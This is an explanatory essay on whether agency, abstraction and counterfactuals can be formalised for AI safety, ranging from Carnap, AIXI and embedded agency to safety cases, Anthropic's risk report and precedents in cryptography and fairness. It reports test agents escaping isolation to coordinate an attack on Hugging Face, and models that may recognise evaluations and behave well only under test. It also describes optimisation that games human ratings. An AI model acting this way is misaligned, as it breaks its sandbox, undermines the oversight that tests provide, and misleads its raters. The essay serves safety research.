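# Whether agency, abstraction and counterfactuals can be formalised for AI safety

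## What does it mean to formalise a concept such as agency?

Formalising a concept means replacing an informal idea with a mathematical definition that people can use to prove results. Agency, roughly the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions, has several candidate definitions but no agreed one. The same is true of abstraction (grouping details into concepts such as "tree" or "price") and counterfactuals (statements about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were otherwise). Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical definitions of these ideas and theorems about them. Judging its results requires a standard for what makes an exact definition good, and the best-known standard comes from philosophy.

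### From "warm" to temperature

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a procedure he called explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that serves the same purposes better. One of his examples was warmth. People can sort things into warm and cold by feel, and they can also rank them by which is warmer. Temperature then puts a number on the ranking, such as 25 degrees centigrade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap saw this progression from a yes-or-no concept to a comparison to a quantity in many sciences.

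Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement, and Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, explains how temperature meets them. Temperature is similar to the old concept of warmth, because a thing that feels warmer than another usually has the higher temperature, although a metal railing and a wooden bench at the same temperature feel different. It is exact, because a thermometer provides a rule for applying it. It is fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful for stating general laws or proving theorems, because temperature, unlike "warmer", appears in the ideal gas law. And it is simple, because both the rule and the laws are short. Carnap considered simplicity the least important criterion, and used it to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other three.

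All four criteria are matters of degree, and similarity and fruitfulness tend to conflict. People once counted whales as fish. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them because it let them state more generalisations about the remaining animals. Carnap approved, since he required only a loose similarity. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, go further and argue that some mismatch is what makes a replacement useful, since one that agreed with the old concept everywhere could teach nobody anything new.

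An explication is therefore never simply correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* uses the example of "planet", which had no binding definition until astronomers adopted one in 2006 that excluded Pluto. The old concept was too vague for any definition to match exactly. One vague word may also need two replacements. Carnap separated two things scientists might mean when they say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis: that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, or that the evidence has made it more probable. Confusing the two leads to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. "Agent" could also turn out to need more than one replacement.

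The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication often changes the subject. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that many philosophical puzzles arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a more exact language exposes this. That seems a fair answer for some puzzles, but Strawson's objection still applies in AI safety, because a theorem about "agents" is reassuring only if the definition covers the machines that people were worried about.

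### The standard picture of an agent

Economists, statisticians and AI researchers already share one explication of rational choice. It represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

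$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ ranges over outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome given the action, and $u(o)$ is its utility. Suppose a walker thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to her whatever the weather (she stays dry but has to carry it). Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is less than 8, so she takes it. If the chance of rain were 10 per cent, leaving it would score 9 and she would go without.

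Describing an agent by its beliefs and goals is fruitful in Carnap's sense, because it lets us prove general results. One result is that someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. For example, a person who gives both "rain" and "no rain" a probability of 0.6 will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar if it doesn't, losing 20 cents whatever the weather. For goals, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

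None of this settles where the probabilities come from. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter filled that gap in 2000 with AIXI, the most complete statement of the standard picture. AIXI is a definition of an ideal agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. At each step it sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI's hypotheses about the environment are all the computer programs that could be producing those returns ("computer program" has an exact meaning here thanks to Alan Turing's 1936 definition of computation). At step $k$ of a life that lasts $m$ steps, its action is:

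$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum covers every program $q$ that outputs exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. This excludes any program that conflicts with what has already happened. Each program has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and short programs dominate. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. Working backwards from the final step, the alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might return and pick the best action at each point. The "arg max" then gives the action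 to take now, which is the one that yields the maximum.

AIXI is an exact definition of an agent that fits on one line. Over any sequence of observations, its predictions are provably worse than those of any computable rival by at most a fixed amount. The proofs that it also *acts* well assume realisability, meaning that the true environment is among its hypotheses. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, but that alone is a weak objection to an idealisation. The stronger objection is that AIXI is unlike the real agents it is meant to describe, which is now usually explained with a pair of cartoon characters.

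### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei is a character in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic because it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs. AIXI is a dualistic agent.

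Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she is trying to understand and change. So is every robot, every person and every AI system running on a real computer. Her situation differs from Alexei's in four ways.

Emmy has no controller. The rule "take the action with the best outcome" requires a function from actions to outcomes, and Alexei's game is such a function. Emmy has only one world, which already contains her and whatever she ends up doing. To evaluate an action she will not take, she has to suppose something that conflicts with the facts about how she works. If she knows herself well enough to be certain she will not take it, the action has probability zero, and calculating $P(o \mid a)$ means dividing zero by zero. This makes counterfactuals hard, and in the five-and-ten problem it leads a simple logical agent to choose a five-dollar bill over a ten. The problem is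 harder still if another robot runs the same code and has had the same experiences. Whether Emmy should reason as though she were deciding for both depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

Emmy is also smaller than her world, which makes both bounded reasoning and abstraction hard. Bayesian updating, the standard way to learn from evidence, starts with a set of complete hypotheses about the world and shifts weight away from those that fit the observations badly. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis. Her time is limited too, so she might know the laws of physics and the exact starting conditions and still not have worked out what follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of one, so it cannot represent this uncertainty. Emmy can think in terms of tables and chairs instead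 of atoms, but then she needs to know when a coarse model is faithful to a finer one, and standard probabilistic reasoning offers little guidance on that. This matters because nearly everything people care about appears only in the coarse models.

Emmy can reason about herself, which brings in self-reference. Demski and Garrabrant compare her to someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and then deliberately build the road differently. No map can be accurate, because the route depends on the map. Emmy can also improve herself or build a successor. She must then decide whether to trust reasoning more powerful than her own, whose conclusions she cannot work out in advance. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules out the most natural way of justifying that trust.

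Finally, Emmy is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, whereas Alexei can treat himself as an indivisible atom. This complication bears most directly on the definition of agency, because nothing in physics marks where Emmy stops and the room begins. Her parts can also work against her. If she sets up a subsystem to earn money for some larger purpose, it may propose plans that earn the money but defeat the purpose. Being made of parts also contributes to the other difficulties. She can modify herself only because she has parts, and imagining a different choice means imagining those parts in an arrangement they could not have reached. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four complications as separate problems.

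An obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions as well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this approach as replacing hypotheses about the environment alone with hypotheses that cover the agent and the environment together. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the simplest version, which they call joint AIXI, in a very simple environment where the reward is always the digit, 0 or 1, that the agent has just sent. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns to predict this reward reliably. The result is limited because an adversary chooses the sequence, and joint AIXI might never produce it on its own. Rescaling the predictions so that they sum to one also restores learning in computable environments without randomness.

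Wyeth and Hutter rate another variant, reflective AIXI, more highly. It relies on an imaginary device that answers questions about machines with access to that same device, and that answers at random when a definite answer would create a paradox. This resolves much of the difficulty with self-reference, but reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of an agent being smaller than its world. In the most thoroughly embedded model, from 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring treat the agent as just a string of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt that it is a useful theory. The model is a clear example of Carnap's tension between likeness and fruitfulness.

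### Causal models and interventions

The expected-utility formula contains an ambiguity that matters even for agents like Alexei. $P(o \mid a)$ could mean the probability of an outcome when one *sees* the action or when one *makes* it happen. Causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop, distinguish the two. A causal model consists of variables joined by arrows, with equations that specify how each variable depends on its direct causes.

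We can model the walker's case with three variables: whether the sky is cloudy, whether it rains, and whether she carries an umbrella. One arrow runs from clouds to rain and another from clouds to umbrella, but no arrow joins umbrella and rain. Half of all days are cloudy, and it rains on 80 per cent of those and never on a clear day. She usually looks outside first, so she carries the umbrella on 90 per cent of cloudy days and 10 per cent of clear ones. Her records therefore show rain on 72 per cent of the days when she had the umbrella and 8 per cent of the days when she did not.

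Today she has to decide before opening the curtains. If she uses the 8 per cent in her calculation, leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.92 × 10 = 9.2, more than the 8 for taking it. She goes out without it, reasoning that days without umbrellas tend to be dry. Demski and Garrabrant describe the reverse mistake of carrying an umbrella to try to make it rain.

An intervention avoids it. To intervene on a variable is to set its value by hand and delete the arrows that lead into it, leaving the rest of the model alone. Pearl writes this with the word "do". With the arrow from clouds to umbrella gone, her choice carries no information about the sky, and the chance of rain is 40 per cent either way:

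$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{no umbrella}) = 0.08 \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{no umbrella})) = 0.40$$

Leaving the umbrella at home now scores 6, so she takes the umbrella. She can also use the same model to answer questions about the past. Suppose she left the umbrella behind, got wet, and wants to know whether the day would have stayed dry if she had carried it. She infers from the rain that there were clouds, holds the day's weather fixed, sets the umbrella variable to "carried", and works forward through the equations, which still give rain.

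The procedure requires someone outside the model to choose the variables and decide which arrows to delete. For Alexei, the place to cut is obvious, because his actions enter the game through the controller. Emmy's action, however, is the output of a program running inside the world. Setting that output by hand means supposing that a fixed program returns something it does not, which contradicts a mathematical fact. If a second robot runs the same program, the cut also changes one robot's action but not the other's.

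## Why do some researchers think safe advanced AI depends on such definitions?

The best-known argument that engineers cannot make advanced AI safe without exact definitions of everything involved comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which set out a programme of theoretical research in 2014. Engineers have made many other things safe without such definitions. If they could do the same with advanced AI, the gaps in the theory of embedded agents would matter mainly to mathematicians.

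### Trusting a machine in situations nobody has tested

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine smarter than people will meet situations and find plans that its designers never imagined, and some of its mistakes could be catastrophic.
2. Good behaviour in tests is therefore not enough. The designers also need to know why the machine will keep behaving well outside the tests.
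3. To know that, they need an exact statement of the problem they want the machine to solve, and a reason to think that this particular machine solves it.
4. Nobody has an exact statement of the problem for an agent that is part of its own world.

They conclude that nobody can be justifiably confident in such a machine until someone supplies the missing definitions.

Their evidence for the first premise includes a 2002 experiment. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to evolve an electronic oscillator. It found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The design passed its test but would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

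Soares and Fallenstein use chess to support the third premise. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no position on a chessboard dictates the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: lay out every possible continuation as a tree and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar foundation for general intelligence.

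These researchers want understanding, which is different from a machine-checked proof that some AI program is safe. They call program verification, in which a computer checks that code meets a written specification, "absolutely crucial", but left it out because many people were already working on it. Verification also cannot begin until somebody has written the specification. Engineers might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but it is much less clear what they would verify about an AI general running an entire war.

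Even a simple goal is hard to specify. Suppose we score a machine by how much diamond the world contains after it acts. Diamond is easy to define as an arrangement of carbon atoms. But the machine may model the world in terms of quantum physics or concepts of its own, and someone then has to specify which parts of that model represent carbon atoms. Soares and Fallenstein list this problem alongside counterfactuals, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors. Five years later, Demski and Garrabrant still described most of these problems as open.

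Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, compares building advanced AI to trying to reach the Moon before anyone has worked out orbital mechanics. The builders have powerful rockets and can make them more powerful, but they don't know where to point them. The Future of Life Institute published an essay on MIRI's research that makes the same comparison and warns that hitting a spot on the Moon takes more than careful pointing. Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers start with the much simpler problem of how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth. Nobody will ever fly that mission, but the answer (about 7.9 kilometres a second, fired horizontally) is the start of a theory of trajectories, and people who cannot work it out are not ready to plan a landing. Similarly, MIRI studied logical uncertainty because every real machine has to cope with it and the standard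 theory leaves it out, not because MIRI foresaw a particular AI failing at a hard sum.

The comparison works only if there is a theory to find, and minds may not follow short laws as planets do. Newton also relied on Kepler's laws, which Kepler derived from decades of Tycho Brahe's measurements, so the history of astronomy is at least as good an argument for studying existing systems closely.

People can also object to the second premise, because we trust many things on their track record alone. The strongest chess programs, for example, now win using neural networks whose judgements nobody can fully explain. But in 2022 researchers found that they could beat a superhuman Go program in most games by luring it into an unusual encirclement. Amateurs could learn the trick, yet years of ordinary play had not exposed the weakness. A long record of success is good evidence about ordinary use, but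 much weaker evidence about situations that an opponent or the machine's own search for a better plan might single out. The second premise is therefore plausible for machines whose first serious failure could be irreversible, but less so for the many systems that people can switch off and repair.

### Goodhart's law

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) starts with what he calls the "obvious stupid idea", in which people label actions or outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. Training chatbots on human ratings is one version of this idea.

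Wentworth sees two ways that training an AI on human labels can go wrong. People will sometimes label bad things as good, and the AI will then learn to produce things that merely look good. Or the labels may be right, but the AI learns some other goal that happened to match them during training. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproducing, but humans came to pursue other goals and invented condoms. Either failure may be minor at first but becomes serious because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimises hard for it. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded weight.

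A small calculation shows why the strength of the optimisation matters, even when the raters are equally good. Suppose a system generates candidate answers and delivers the one that human raters would score highest. Ordinary answers are worth between 0 and 10, and the raters score them to within one point. But one answer in 10,000 is a fraud that is worth −50 and would be rated 15. Since no ordinary answer can be rated above 11, the system delivers a fraud whenever the candidates include one. The chance of that is 0.1 per cent if the system compares 10 candidates, about 10 per cent if it compares 1,000, and over 99.99 per cent if it compares 100,000.

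Wentworth argues that safety requires definitions that capture the concept itself, because powerful AI will optimise very hard and approximate measures fail under hard optimisation. He calls such a definition a "True Name". He uses an example from information theory to answer the common suspicion that every measure is approximate and that Goodhart's law is therefore inescapable.

Imagine engineers who want to be sure that stray radio signals from a device reveal nothing about the signals inside it. They might check that the two have zero correlation. But suppose the internal signal $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leaked signal $Y$ is its square. The correlation is exactly zero, yet an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows what the internal signal was. The engineers should have checked the mutual information:

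$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,\,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

This is the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Here it is about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify $X$ completely. It is zero only when the two signals are independent, in which case no method can extract anything from the leak.

The example shows that some concepts have definitions that hold however hard someone tries to defeat them. Such a definition can still leave out a lot. Zero mutual information between the secret and the radio signal does not protect the secret if the device's power consumption reveals it or a clerk sells it, so the engineers still have to think of every channel through which it could leak.

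Wentworth also acknowledges that developers might stumble on a way to align AI without the right definition, just as competitive markets and reputations solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. But he answers that they might equally stumble into failure, and without the right definition they would not find out until too late. People have several times got both markets and encryption disastrously wrong by accident.

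Developers could also make the system optimise less. If the system in the example picked at random from the top-rated hundredth of a very large pool, the chance of delivering a fraud would be at most 1 per cent. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, analysed rules of this kind in 2015. They give up much of the benefit of a powerful search, which a competitor may be unwilling to do. Still, they show that a measure only has to remain reliable under the amount of optimisation a system actually applies, and developers can partly determine that amount by experiment.

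Goodhart's law does not by itself show that safety requires a mathematics of agency. Wentworth is not sure that human values have a True Name at all. He suggests that definitions of "goal" and "optimiser" might be enough, because developers could then inspect a trained system for a goal they never intended. Those definitions seem to require others, and his list includes world models, abstraction and counterfactuals. He makes a good case that rough measures become dangerous under strong optimisation. His case that these concepts have exact definitions is weaker, because his main example, mutual information, concerns something much simpler than a goal.

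### What a safety case requires

Both of these arguments are about machines far more capable than people. Austin Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, starts instead from ordinary engineering practice. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended the same practice for the most advanced AI models. Some people hope that such well-tested methods will make a deep theory of intelligence unnecessary.

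Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, replies that anyone who applies the methods to advanced AI soon runs into the questions that agent foundations studies. An engineer begins by drawing a system boundary around what the designer is responsible for. Some risks go unaddressed if the boundary is too small, and the designer has to answer for things beyond their control if it is too large. The engineer then specifies an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and decides what counts as harm.

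These steps are fairly easy for a self-driving shuttle. The system is the vehicle and its software, the domain might be a few mapped streets in daylight, and harm is mostly injury and damage. The steps are harder for an AI agent that writes its own tools, rents servers and starts copies of itself. It is hard to say whether the copies count as part of the system. The domain is whatever the agent can reach over the internet, and the agent's own actions change it. Harm usually means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, which raises the problem of counterfactuals again.

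An incident in July 2026 shows that where the boundary of an agent is drawn matters in practice. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. A safety case that treated each agent as a separate system would not have covered the group that carried out the attack.

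One reply to Long's argument is that engineers choose a system's boundary rather than discover it. An airline can decide whether to include the crew without a theory of where an aircraft ends. An AI company could likewise draw its boundary around all the agents it runs, and redraw it after a surprise like the one in July. The assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument about deployment "in a given context", so some choice of context is part of the method. This reply counts against the idea that a company must solve agency before it can write a safety case. It is weaker when the system itself, unlike a shuttle, can search for whatever the chosen boundary left out.

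Other researchers think safety engineering is the wrong model because it was developed to manage very complicated machines, and a machine that might work against its operators poses a different kind of problem. If they are right, Long's argument becomes somewhat less important, but the hope that established methods will be enough is weakened even more.

Some people agree that this understanding is missing but draw a political conclusion rather than a theoretical one. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects companies under commercial pressure to produce safety cases anyway, and auditors to approve them on unprincipled grounds. He proposes slowing AI development now and using the time to build a science of risk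 assessment.

### How far present methods go

Many researchers at AI companies expect training, testing and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) to be enough if done well. They can point out that today's models learn from human writing and mostly do as people ask. When something goes wrong, developers can study the actual system and fix it, whereas a theorist has to guess which features of future machines will matter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that people's view of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, depends on how hard they think the problems are. Anthropic looks good to those who think the problems are hard but within reach of its approach, while those who think they are much harder than that see a grim outlook for every company.

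Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to make this kind of case. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in the previous edition, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One of the report's main claims is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across a model's behaviour. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and the results of alignment tests. It says each of these alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely".

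The four kinds of evidence support the conclusion "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness, and they may. A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, which would undermine this year's results and much of the experience with earlier models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on an earlier Claude model and warned that models' awareness of being evaluated might be weakening alignment tests. Anthropic lists the same possibility among the limitations of its argument.

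In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought on balance that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

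This strongly supports one of the theorists' premises, that present methods cannot rule out misalignment in a leading model. A judgement of low risk that depends on limited capabilities will also stop holding as models improve. But nothing in the review implies that a definition of agency would have helped. Better monitoring, tests that models cannot recognise and fuller access for evaluators would address most of METR's complaints without a new theorem. They could not provide the guarantee about untested situations that Soares and Fallenstein asked for, and quite possibly nothing will.

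### MIRI changes course

In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that early theoretical work might prove irrelevant, but they thought making no preparations was riskier. They said smarter-than-human machines might be ten years away or a hundred. MIRI's confidence in its research then fell. In 2017 it started new projects that involved more engineering, and it kept most of the results private. At the end of 2020 it reported that these projects had made limited progress and that its leaders were looking for something more promising. Yudkowsky and Soares came to feel that their past alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction good enough to become MIRI's focus.

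In January 2024 MIRI announced that its priorities would be policy first, public communication second and research third. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It would keep funding some technical work, but it had become more pessimistic about that work's chances of succeeding unless policy gave the field more time. MIRI's agent foundations team left the organisation later that year.

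MIRI had not rejected its original premises. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of its position, still holds that building superintelligence with anything like current understanding would probably lead to human extinction. It also does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. That possibility made it hard to justify relying on a research programme that had produced no usable theory of agency in ten years, even for people who thought such a theory necessary.

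The change is some evidence against the agenda, because the people who believed in it most and had worked on it longest judged that it would not succeed in time. That may be because the problems are very hard, because few people ever worked on them, or because some of the concepts have no exact definition, and we cannot tell which from MIRI's experience alone.

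## When have vague concepts been made precise, and when has it failed?

Attempts in other fields to make vague concepts precise give some idea of what to expect for "agent". Supporters of formal work on AI safety often cite two successes, computation and secure encryption. Attempts to define fairness and knowledge have had less clear-cut results.

### Computation

Long before electronic computers, mathematicians spoke of "effective" methods, such as the school procedure for long division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, and is something a person could carry out unaided. This description is clear enough for recognising an effective method, but proving that none exists is harder because the proof has to cover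 every possible method. The mathematician David Hilbert wanted an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of a standard system of logic is provable. To prove that there wasn't one, mathematicians first needed a precise definition of "effective method".

Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936) starts from a person calculating with pencil and paper. The person can take in only a few squares of the page at once, tell apart only finitely many symbols, and be in only finitely many "states of mind". The symbols in view and the state of mind determine what the person writes, where they look next and what state they enter. A simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape can copy each of these steps. Turing called a number computable if such a machine can write down its decimal expansion.

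"State of mind" is a vague phrase, so Turing also gave a version without it. In this version, the person does only one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets it, so they have to leave a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. The note is itself made of symbols, and together with the symbols on the paper it determines everything that follows.

Turing admitted that any argument for his definition would have to appeal to intuition. To support it, he showed that it covers π, *e* and all the real solutions of ordinary polynomial equations. In an appendix, he outlined a proof that it matches a definition that Alonzo Church had reached independently, starting from rules for rewriting formulas. Church's circle had already shown that Church's definition was equivalent to a third, by Kurt Gödel, but Gödel remained doubtful and was persuaded only when he read Turing's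 analysis of a person calculating.

The definition also let Turing prove that Hilbert's method does not exist. For any machine, he constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A method for telling whether a formula is provable would therefore also tell whether a machine ever prints a 0. But no machine can do that for every machine. If one could, a second machine could apply the test to its own description and print a 0 exactly when the test predicts that it never will, so the prediction would be wrong either way. Turing's paper also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine once it has that machine's instructions. General-purpose computers rest on this principle.

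Even this theory, though correct, became a poor guide to learning machines, according to *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on its later history. The essay cites thinkers such as Roger Penrose, who concluded from theorems about logic that calculation could never reproduce mathematical understanding. Yet AI systems now prove important new theorems. According to the essay, the theory misled people because logicians pictured a program as a short, fixed set of instructions that must always give the right answer, whereas a trained network absorbs a vast amount of messy data and usually works. An exact definition of agency could likewise be correct and still leave out most of what matters about a particular AI system.

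### Secure encryption

In the 1970s cryptographers thought of a good cipher as one that an eavesdropper could not undo. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman made this more exact with the trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret piece of information. In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali raised two objections. A function that is hard to reverse for a random number might be easy to reverse for an English sentence, which is what people mostly send. It might also hide a message as a whole while revealing part of it. Two people playing cards over the telephone cannot use a cipher that reveals the suit of a hidden card, even if it hides everything else. Richard Lipton had already found that one proposed scheme for telephone poker leaked a bit of information about each card.

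Their definition compares an attacker who has intercepted the encrypted message with one who has not. Whatever the first can work out in a reasonable time, the second must be able to work out too. In symbols:

$$\Pr[A(c) = g(m)] \;\le\; \max_v \Pr[g(m) = v] + \varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is the message, $c$ is its encrypted form, $A$ is any efficient program the attacker might run, $g(m)$ is any fact about the message, and $\varepsilon$ is an amount that becomes negligible as the key gets longer. Suppose 70 per cent of a broker's messages are orders to buy and the rest are orders to sell. An attacker who always guesses "buy" is right 70 per cent of the time without intercepting anything. The cipher is secure if intercepting the encrypted messages does not noticeably improve the attacker's guesses about this or any other fact.

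Goldwasser and Micali also gave a definition that works like a game. The attacker chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one of them, picked by a coin toss. The encryption is secure if the attacker cannot guess which message it was noticeably more than half the time. Andrew Yao proposed a third definition based on information theory. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, showed that the three definitions are essentially equivalent, though they look very different.

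One surprising consequence was that encryption has to involve chance. If anyone can encrypt a message and the same message always produces the same result, an attacker can encrypt "buy" and "sell" and see which one matches the intercepted message. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, each bit therefore has many possible encodings. A toy version uses remainders after division by 15. The sender encodes a 1 as 1 or 4, which are squares in this arithmetic, and a 0 as 2 or 8, which are not. A receiver who knows that 15 is 3 × 5 can tell them apart by dividing by 3, since the squares leave a remainder of 1 and the others leave 2. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and the scheme relies on the assumption that nobody can tell the two groups apart without knowing the factors. Goldwasser and Micali did not prove this assumption, but they did prove that any successful attack on the scheme would provide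 an efficient way to tell the groups apart.

So the definition separates what security is from whether a mathematical problem is as hard as people think. The difference became important in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat, but they are moving their own systems to newer standards that rest on different mathematics. The discovery undermines assumptions about hardness but does not affect the definition of secrecy. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people should trust a cipher because it has survived serious scrutiny, and that the absence of attacks alone means little.

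The definition doesn't cover attackers who alter messages or trick the receiver into decrypting some of them, so cryptographers had to write further definitions for these attacks. In the toy scheme, an attacker who multiplies an intercepted number by 2 and takes the remainder turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. The attacker can change "buy" to "sell" this way without being able to read either.

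### Fairness and knowledge

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind the program replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Each side had a reasonable idea of fairness, and a made-up example shows how both could be right. Imagine a tool that gives each defendant a score of either 80 or 20 per cent, and suppose the scores are accurate in both groups:

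| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80 per cent | 50, of whom 40 reoffend | 20, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Score of 20 per cent | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| High scores among those who do not reoffend | 10 of 50 (20 per cent) | 4 of 68 (6 per cent) |
| Low scores among those who reoffend | 10 of 50 (20 per cent) | 16 of 32 (50 per cent) |

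A harmless person in group A is more than three times as likely to get a high score as a harmless person in group B. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that better statistics could not have removed the conflict. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $x$ the average score of those who do not, and $y$ the average score of those who do. If the scores are accurate, the average score in the group equals $p$:

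$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p$$

For the tool to treat both groups alike in the other sense, $x$ and $y$ must be the same in each. But if the groups have different values of $p$, the equation can hold for both only when $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, meaning the tool predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. No realistic tool can therefore satisfy both kinds of fairness when the rates are unequal.

This is a failure if the aim was to find the one true definition of fairness. The mathematics was still useful, because it ended a confused argument and showed designers what they had to choose between. "Safe" and "aligned" may also turn out to combine requirements that conflict.

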